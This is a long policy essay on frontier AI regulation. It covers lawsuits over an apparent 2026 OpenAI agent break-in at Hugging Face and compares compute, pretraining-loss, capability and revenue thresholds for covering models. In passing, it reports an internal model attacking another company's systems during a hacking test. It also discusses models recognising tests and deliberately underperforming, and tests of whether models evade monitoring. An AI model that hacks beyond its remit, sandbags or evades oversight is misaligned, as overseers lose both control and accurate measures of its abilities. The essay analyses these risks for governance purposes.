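- On November 16, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that California had filed a lawsuit blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards.

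In their letter, the states also told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it met certain conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A short halt was reasonable, but a long one would have been a mistake because developers use such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous.

Lawsuits also discourage candour. OpenAI's admission that monitoring would have caught the attack early is useful evidence for a plaintiff, so the next company may publish less. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially, and American law keeps the official crash investigators' reports out of damages suits, so victims have to prove their case with other evidence. Barkett and colleagues recommend similar institutions for AI, though the legal protection would require legislation.

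Insurers could charge careless developers more, as the nuclear industry's insurer did, but they need a record of past losses to set a price. Some are avoiding the risk instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. If developers had to report incidents, insurers would have some of the data they need.

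Business customers can demand audits, security certificates and prompt notice of problems, and a bank that spends millions on a model has the bargaining power to get them. But customers mainly use that power to protect themselves. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it supplies with ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the hacking test. No customer was monitoring the July test, and OpenAI hadn't used those protections in it, partly because the test measured hacking ability.

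### Where these forces may be enough

Opponents of new rules can make a decent case from the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face caught the intruder, and nobody died. OpenAI published a long report, tightened its security and delayed its own research. California sued within about four months. All this happened even though the state's AI law didn't require a report.

Existing law and commercial pressure may well be enough to deal with limited, traceable harms like this one, or those caused when a model gives a company's customers bad advice, leaks their data or deletes their files. Such failures are common enough that customers can learn which products to avoid and insurers can eventually price the risk. A special licensing system for them would probably cost more than it saved.

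These forces work less well when the victim doesn't know about the harm. Australia couldn't sue or complain about the Medicare break-in for 84 days because it didn't know about it. A narrow duty to report serious intrusions would fix most of this problem without delaying releases. These forces fail almost completely against an anonymous attacker with an open-weight model, or an epidemic that costs more than any developer is worth.

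Customers and insurers also put less pressure on a company over models it uses only for its own research. Customers can't refuse to buy a model that isn't for sale, and an insurer may not know that it exists. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these internal models.

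## How well current thresholds pick out dangerous models

A law can cover models that a developer uses only for its own research, provided they are above the law's threshold. If lawmakers set the threshold too low, developers of harmless models pay for tests and paperwork that protect nobody, and if they set it too high, a dangerous model can come into use without any required testing.

Suppose developers train twelve models in a year, and three of them are dangerous. Five models use more than 10^26 operations, including two of the dangerous ones. Another six use between 10^25 and 10^26, including the third dangerous one. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 catches the third dangerous model but also burdens five more harmless ones. If developers must publish a report that costs $2 million per model, lowering the threshold wastes $10 million. If each model must undergo a month-long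 review that costs society $1 billion, it wastes $5 billion. The same threshold can therefore be too high for a disclosure law and too low for a licensing law.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed S.B. 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

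### The lines lawmakers have drawn

| Rule | Status | Main threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, safety duties | In force | More than 10^25 operations | The Commission can also designate a model below the line |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | In force in California; from January 2027 in the other two | More than 10^26 operations | In California and New York, the heavier duties need more than $500 million in annual revenue |
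| California's S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Training also had to cost more than $100 million |
| Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Revoked in 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Executive Order 14409 (Trump) | In force, voluntary | No public number | The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified hacking tests |
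| Amodei's proposal of June 2026 | Proposed | More than 10^25 operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the EU's expensive safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in that category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can also place a model there based on its capabilities.

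Falling chip prices would have raised, every year, the amount of compute a model needed to be covered by S.B. 1047, which would have applied only to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. If the price halved, the same training run would cost $70 million and the bill would not cover it. Meanwhile, better algorithms were making models below the threshold more capable.

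People who want an international limit on training disagree even more about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four specified thresholds. Two would ban training runs above 10^27 operations, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. The strictest would also license or monitor runs from 10^22 operations. The proposals have similar aims, but their thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of up to a thousand, which suggests that nobody has good evidence about where the danger begins.

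### The case for training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, because it follows from the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it. Training most language models takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta could therefore have known before it started that the model would be above the European threshold and below the American ones. A developer can't test what a model can do until it has built the model.

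Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises the standard argument that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large training run uses a lot of electricity, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and a developer can count the operations a run uses. Data and algorithms are much harder to find, withhold or measure.

Training compute is easier to count than to verify, though. Ansari points out that the EU, Britain and the United States have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. Cloud companies' records could help check them. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to hide a training run.

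Researchers disagree on whether compute is a good enough proxy for risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts them into three groups: those who support compute thresholds if lawmakers design them well, those who would avoid them because they consider compute a poor proxy, and those who would use them only alongside a closer measure of risk.

### How a capable model can stay below the line

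Better algorithms are the most obvious way for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests.

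Meanwhile, frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to an estimate Ansari cites. At that rate, a developer would go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year and also misses more capable ones. Raising or lowering it can fix one problem but makes the other worse.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between compute and ability. California's law requires developers to include it in their compute count, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add far more ability than one spent on pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, and that the change roughly coincided with the new emphasis on reinforcement learning. A larger model can also be less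 capable at some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a very large pretrained model, but in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst at Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Developers and users can also spend compute after training, by letting the model think longer or try many times. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the main compute thresholds don't count any of this. The paper suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts.

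The gain from repeated attempts depends on how easily someone can tell which answers work. If a model has a 2% chance of writing a working exploit on each attempt, 100 attempts give an 87% chance that at least one works, and the attacker's computer can test them all automatically. Testing each recipe for a pathogen, however, might take weeks in a laboratory. Repeated attempts therefore probably make training compute a worse guide to hacking ability than to biological danger.

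Developers can also build on a model that already exists, for example by distillation. If a large model uses 200 billion parameters to produce a trillion tokens of answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10^23 operations. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on the answers takes another 1.2 × 10^23. The total is about a two-hundredth of the American threshold, even if the small model ends up nearly as good at one dangerous task. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. S.B. 1047 had a similar rule for fine-tuning, with a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

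Specialised models need less compute. ESM3, which designs proteins, was trained with about 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold, so it isn't automatically classified as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. ESM3 used about ten times the threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. Setting a lower threshold for one kind of training data is sensible because it catches models like ESM3 without covering every chatbot trained with the same amount of compute.

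*Small models, big threats* (2026) found that current schemes allow enough compute for several kinds of harmful campaign. It also measured the compute ordinary users need for work such as predicting protein structures, filtering spam and transcribing calls, and concluded that a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt many of these uses.

### The Claude models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outsiders had assumed far more. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another Anthropic founder clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. These models therefore fall below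 the 10^26 threshold even by California's broad count.

The statement doesn't cover every Claude model. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, replied to backslashN that Mythos and Fable may well have used more compute. He had previously guessed that one of the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. If Kaplan's statement covered that model, the guess was at least three times too high, and regulators who relied on it would have wrongly placed the model above the American threshold. Nesov also guesses that improvements found in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If so, a model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations at the start of the year would now need only about 10^26.

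Consider a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations by a company with several billion dollars in revenue.

| Duty | Does it apply to this model? |
|---|---|
| Cover the model in a published safety framework and follow it (California, New York) | No |
| Publish a summary of its risk assessment on release (California) | No |
| Report a critical safety incident involving it (California, New York) | No, though California encourages developers to do so |
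| Let an outside auditor check how the framework was applied to it (Illinois) | No |
| Assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents (EU) | Yes |
| Offer the government early access (Executive Order 14409) | Only if officials decide to cover it, and then voluntarily |

California's special protection for employees who report a catastrophic risk is also weaker for this model, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks from frontier models. The state's general whistleblower law still applies.

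California's law requires a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to have a framework for that model. The company can choose to treat its smaller models the same way, and Anthropic's framework is based on capabilities rather than compute. But the law doesn't require the company to keep its commitments about the smaller models. This is a large gap in a law about the most capable models, and it appeared within a year of the law taking effect. Nothing suggests that Anthropic deliberately kept its models below the threshold, since saving money is reason enough to use less compute.

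The EU's threshold looks better after this disclosure. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26, with periodic reviews, because training runs were getting larger. If the EU had done so, most of the year's Claude models would have lost their automatic classification there too. Amodei's proposed threshold of 10^25 would presumably still cover most of them.

A treaty that inspectors would enforce by counting chips faces a bigger problem because, as backslashN points out, such plans assume that a dangerous model needs a very large cluster. Nesov replies that the size of the problem depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which might still be well above 10^26 FLOP.

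### OpenAI's proposal to measure loss

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers instead use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss, which he reported under its other name, log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

To calculate a model's loss, a tester gives it text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The tester shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in the test. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and a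 perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI's figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, look like this when turned back into probabilities:

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
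| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects but can't yet name |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He wants developers to agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's methods for monitoring models' written reasoning. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he didn't name a first limit or a date.

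Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms. A developer that finds a better algorithm may use the same amount of compute or less, but its model's loss will still fall. Developers can also forecast loss reasonably well from smaller runs, which would let them stop before they reached a limit.

The limit might matter soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier pace but takes less than five months at the new one.

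There is some doubt about that acceleration. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, for instance because newer models train on more code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that it is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

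### The objections to a limit on loss

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Companies test their models on different text and split it into tokens differently, so their average losses per token are not directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. The average is 1.0 if the sentence is split into 12 tokens, but 0.75 if it is split into 16. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a naive limit on loss per token first. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to object. The problem is fairly easy to fix, as OpenAI employees quickly replied, by averaging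 over characters and using the same text for everyone.

It is harder to stop a developer from making its model's loss look worse than it is. A model that can never write the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, as Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. A subtler method would be to make the model worse at one token in a hundred, such as those used to format dates. If its loss on those tokens rose by 2, its average loss would rise by 0.02, enough to move it from 0.69 to 0.71 and out of the range that worries OpenAI. A regulator who saw only the final loss wouldn't notice, though an auditor with access to the training code might.

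The most damaging objection is that later training can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. These are the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives from the comparison:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
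|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI had trained it to reason. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum. Loss is therefore nearly useless for showing that a model is safe, though a very low loss would still be a good reason to examine the model closely.

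Mowshowitz sees the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, he fitted a line to predict each model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued under a limit. His estimate avoids the measurement problems above because he used the same text for every model and adjusted for differences in their tokens. He isn't sure that it applies to closed models.

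It may also be too optimistic about the limit, because companies in the study were free to improve their models in either way. Under a limit, they would move staff and chips into later training, which would presumably speed up progress there. According to Faisal, Kaplan warns that developers might build smaller pretrained models and then apply more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for getting results, including by methods its developer never intended. The limit is meant to give safety researchers more time, but it could leave them with models that are harder to trust.

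### Capability tests

Kaplan would replace a single limit with several measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results.

The capability score would correctly rank o1 above GPT-4o, but a general score doesn't distinguish useful abilities from dangerous ones. One model could gain ten points by getting better at law and medicine, while another gained two by learning to break into power stations. A limit on the overall score could then restrict the first model and allow the second, even though the second is more dangerous.

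Most safety frameworks rely on narrower tests, each for a single danger such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the most direct kind, in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without. How much more often they succeed with the model is an estimate of how much it would help a real attacker.

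Of the methods in use, trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who don't come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they need many participants. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% with it. With 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 25 percentage points, so researchers can't tell whether the model doubles the success rate or has no effect. With 200 in each group, it runs from about 3 to 17. A developer that releases a new model every few months will struggle to recruit and supervise 400 people each time.

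Cheaper tests use fixed questions, and models are getting too good for them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities fall below some level. A test can show this only if the model gets some questions wrong, because a perfect score establishes only the model's minimum ability. The essay suggests trying unsolved problems, though success at open mathematics problems is weak evidence of what a model can do with pathogens.

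A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, since the testers may have prompted it poorly. Pachocki himself expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested as their loss falls, and a model that notices could do worse on purpose. Loss is harder for a model to fake, because testers calculate it directly from the probabilities the pretrained model assigns to text.

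Legal capability thresholds also leave developers unsure which models are covered. Under the EU's AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* objects that this definition, read on its own, would cover any leading model, even one that near-perfect safeguards made harmless. Because the standard is relative, a model could also stop qualifying as newer models surpass it, although it would be no less dangerous. The executive order's hacking tests avoid the first problem because they deal with a particular danger, but they are classified, so developers can't run them to find out whether a model meets the threshold.

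### The size of the developer

A threshold based on the company avoids many of these arguments. Revenue appears in audited accounts, and a large company can't bring its revenue below $500 million by improving its algorithms. If a law covered every advanced model from a large AI developer, it would apply whether or not the developer had used distillation or reinforcement learning, and whether or not training had taken 5 × 10^25 operations.

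Revenue is a good guide to which developers can afford to comply with regulation, but it doesn't reliably identify those that could cause a disaster. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but has no product has no revenue, and a developer that gives its models away may have very little. Amodei's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover the laboratory, but perhaps not the developer that gives its models away. A threshold based only on size could also cover a supermarket chain that trains a model to forecast demand, unless lawmakers counted only AI revenue or AI spending.

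California's revenue test also lags. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that passes $500 million early in 2026 takes on the heavier duties only in January 2027. By then it may have released several models.

When lawmakers combine measures, coverage depends heavily on whether a model must meet all of them or only one. California's heavier duties apply only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its developer has more than $500 million in revenue, so a dangerous model that falls short on either measure avoids them. A company with billions in revenue can therefore release a frontier model outside the law if the model is below the compute threshold. In the EU, a model qualifies if it exceeds the compute threshold or the Commission designates it, so officials can add a dangerous model that the threshold misses. To do that, they need to know enough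 about models below the threshold to recognise a dangerous one, but the developers of those models have to tell them the least.

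## How to set thresholds from evidence

Lawmakers chose training compute largely because developers can count it, then hoped that it would track danger. A threshold based on evidence starts with the harm and works back to the number. A regulator would:

1. Name the harm, such as attackers using a model to break into power companies.
2. Choose an outcome that people can observe and that comes close to the harm.
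3. Pick cheap indicators that are available before release.
4. Check how well each indicator predicted the outcome in past models.
5. Set the cut-off by weighing the cost of missing a dangerous model against the cost of burdening harmless ones.
6. Attach duties in proportion to the danger.
7. Decide in advance when the number will change, and on what evidence.

No government seems to have set a frontier AI threshold this way so far.

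### From the harm to an indicator

Setting a threshold starts with identifying the harm, because the harm determines what is worth measuring. The California Report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends matching the measure to the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare startups should base its threshold on company size, and one meant to prevent misuse should use models' scores on tests of the dangerous ability. A law meant to address widespread disruption should use the number of people and businesses that depend on a model, much as the EU imposes stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

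Timing also limits the choice of threshold. A developer learns how many people use a model only after release, so a threshold based on user numbers would come too late to require careful handling of the training data.

Outsiders also need to be able to check the measure. New York City's law on automated hiring tools in effect let employers decide whether it covered them. Researchers looked at 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit.

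The outcome is harder to choose because there are no past cases of the worst harms. A regulator instead needs a smaller event that happens often enough to measure and would probably come before the disaster. For an engineered epidemic, this could be novices completing the main laboratory steps with a model's help. For hacking, it could be working attacks on real software.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used the Chinese model GLM 5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. But it also reported that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 launched in June. A regulator would therefore see a serious danger if it counted working attacks, and none so far if it counted incidents among the public.

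Both findings could be right, because criminals may not have used the ability yet, and figures about individual adults could miss an attack on a power company. It would be sensible to use working attacks to decide which models to examine, and to use incidents to learn whether the danger is materialising.

### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose a regulator has data on 100 past models, and thorough testing has shown that 8 of them are dangerous. The regulator is considering two cut-offs on the same easily measured indicator.

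| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Harmless models flagged | 32 of 92 | 5 of 92 |
| Cost of reviews at $2 million each | $80 million | $20 million |

The low cut-off costs $60 million more and catches three more dangerous models, which works out to $20 million per additional model. It is worth choosing if missing a dangerous model would cost society more than $20 million on average, or more than $40 million if a review prevents the harm only half the time.

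That is very little compared with the frontier risks that worry legislators, so the low cut-off looks right if the review doesn't delay the release. If each review instead delayed a release by a month, and each delay cost society $1 billion, the low cut-off would cost $30 billion more. It would then be worth choosing only if a missed model cost more than $10 billion.

### How much eight cases can show

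Eight dangerous models are too few for a precise estimate. The high cut-off caught 63% of them, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 24% to 91%. The low cut-off caught all eight, three more than the high cut-off, but even that result is consistent with missing more than a third of dangerous models in future. The true difference between the two cut-offs could be anywhere from less than one in eight dangerous models to about six in eight, so the break-even cost of a missed model could be as low as $10 million or as high as $88 million.

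This uncertainty matters only if resolving it could change which cut-off officials choose. If they think a missed model would cost about $1 billion, the low cut-off is better anywhere in that range, so they would gain nothing by waiting for more data. If they think it would cost $30 million, more data could change their choice.

The labels may also be wrong. If one of the three extra models labelled dangerous was harmless, the low cut-off catches only two more dangerous models and the break-even cost rises to $30 million. If testers missed two dangerous models among the 27 labelled harmless that only the low cut-off flags, the break-even cost falls to $12 million.

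A regulator who tests only the models above its current threshold has a worse problem, because it never finds the dangerous models below the threshold, which therefore appears to miss none. Testing some of the unflagged models at random would correct this, though a small sample gives only modest reassurance. In the example, 60 models fall below the low cut-off. If the regulator tested 20 of them at random and found none dangerous, it could be 95% confident that no more than six of the 60 were dangerous.

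A cut-off chosen to fit past models will also perform better on those models than on new ones, so the regulator should check it against models released later. Many of the 100 models would share a developer and methods with others in the set, so together they would provide less evidence than 100 unrelated models.

Pooling old test results would help regulators set thresholds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper funded by Google DeepMind, describes a statistical method for putting scores from many tests on one scale. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, even if they were released years apart. The scale measures general ability, though, so a regulator would still have to find out how well it predicts a particular danger.

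### A cheap filter, then better tests

Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on training compute alone. They suggest that lawmakers, if they use compute at all, use it as an easy-to-apply first filter to find models that deserve closer examination.

Suppose the low cut-off is a compute threshold that selects 40 models, and each is then given a capability test that costs $200,000. The test flags 7 of the 8 dangerous models and 4 of the 32 harmless ones. Only these 11 models go on to the $2 million review.

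| Method | Total cost | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| High cut-off, then full review | $20 million | 5 |
| Low cut-off, capability test, then full review | $30 million | 7 |
| Low cut-off, then full review | $80 million | 8 |

Adding the test saves $50 million compared with reviewing all 40 models, but the test misses one dangerous model. If a full review meant a month's delay, the test would avoid 29 of those delays, worth $29 billion to society.

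Later tests can't catch a model that the compute filter never selected, so the filter has to be set low and there should be another way to bring a model under review. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below a filter of 10^26 operations. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model below the compute threshold that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can then consider other evidence, such as the model's test results or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

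### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits harm directly, rather than the compute or ability that might lead to it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage.

Other industries already have such limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, companies whose risks fall between two such limits must keep reducing those risks until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

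Risk thresholds are useful mainly because they put different dangers on the same scale, so a developer can see whether it is spending heavily on a small hacking risk while neglecting a larger biological one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company with a finished product to persuade itself that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, one in ten uses a particular model, and the model raises a group's chance of success by one percentage point. The model would then cause one extra attack a century. If each of the three figures could be three times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one extra attack every four years to one every 2,700 years.

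The historical record doesn't narrow down the annual chance of a disaster much. To be 95% confident from that record alone that the chance is below 1%, people would need about 300 years without a disaster.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies mainly use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how a model's abilities could cause harm, and find the ability level at which the risk becomes too high. If the limit in the example were one extra attack every thousand years, the model could raise a group's chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point. No affordable trial could detect such a small change directly, so testers would have to measure how much the model helps with individual steps, where the differences are larger.

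This exercise is worthwhile even if the final number is unreliable, because it shows people what they disagree about. Someone who thinks the limit is too strict has to argue that there are fewer groups than assumed, that they would use the model less, or that it would help them less. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Leaving the decision to regulators would partly answer the objection that private companies shouldn't make it for everyone else.

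### Duties in proportion

A single cut-off treats a model just above it very differently from an almost identical model just below it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes something closer to the rules for banks, which have to hold more capital when they take more risk. A developer would calculate a score for each model that it uses internally:

*score* = *effective training compute* × *autonomy* × *reach*

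Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1. A model with effective compute of 10^26 operations, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10^25. If the same model were in a well-sealed laboratory, with a reach of 0.01, it would score a fiftieth of that. Higher scores would bring more isolation, slower deployment and more frequent audits. Mehta also sets a minimum reach for highly capable models so that nobody treats a sealed one as harmless. That seems wise after the break-in at Hugging Face.

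Mehta would also count the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. An hour with full access to the model's parameters counts as a whole hour and an hour with only the public interface counts as a fifth, so 500 hours of fully independent testing through the public interface would count as 100. These weights are illustrative, but the idea is good because it gives developers a reason to grant testers more access.

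The risk score is less convincing. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models of the day, so a model's score could fall just because a rival released a more autonomous one. More generally, capability scores are better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. A model that scores 150 isn't necessarily 50% more dangerous than one that scores 100. A few broad tiers would be easier to defend than a formula:

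| What the evidence shows | Duty |
|---|---|
| The model is above the compute filter | Register it, take a standard capability test and report incidents |
| The test finds a dangerous ability or is inconclusive | Undergo an outside review with a fixed deadline |
| The review finds a serious danger without adequate safeguards | Hold the release, or restrict internal use, until the safeguards work |

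### The data that exist

Capability tests provide the most data, but the tests go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' ability to do AI research is also becoming harder to measure. Controlled studies of how much a model helps novices are a closer measure of harm, but they are slow and need hundreds of participants.

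Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a short, precise list of reportable events and widening it as officials learn what they are missing. They would require developers to report incidents and let users report voluntarily. They warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as happens with doctors and vaccine reactions. Officials also need to know how much people used each model, because ten incidents in a million conversations are far more worrying than ten in a billion.

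In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains each choice. Anthropic wants to notice if AI moves from collaborating on research to leading it, for example by choosing its direction. It measures oversight because agents now pass work on to dozens of other agents, and computing power because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

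The measures could give early warning that people are losing control of AI research, though none of them records any harm. They also cover what happens inside a company before a release, which most thresholds do not. The figures on computing power would be the easiest for outsiders to check. The other two measures depend heavily on definitions. For instance, if an employee approves a thousand agent actions an hour, a company could call that human oversight even though nobody has properly looked at them.

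One company's figures can't show what level of AI-led research tends to come before trouble. For now, a law requiring every frontier developer to report these figures under the same definitions makes more sense than one setting a threshold on them.

### Why the data are hard to trust

Some models can recognise a test and do badly on purpose. The most capable models are probably the best at hiding what they can do, so tests would tend to underestimate the very models that thresholds are most meant to catch. Testers can partly counter this by training a copy of the model to perform as well as it can on the dangerous task. They should also investigate suspiciously poor results.

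Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to test indicators on past models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems. The report says outsiders can still estimate training compute, but Kaplan has since said that these estimates have typically been too high for Claude models. Developers could give officials the exact figures in confidence. Bommasani and colleagues think this carries little commercial risk if the government keeps the information secure.

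Developers also do most of the measuring, and a company that will face stricter duties above a threshold has a reason to find that it is just below it. This can happen without dishonesty, because reasonable methods often give different results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic's own threshold was a doubling caused by AI. An honest analyst could have put the speedup above or below two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

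Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering their analysis method before they see the results. A regulator could require the same for any measurement that determines whether a duty applies. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones the company picked.

### The dispute over evidence

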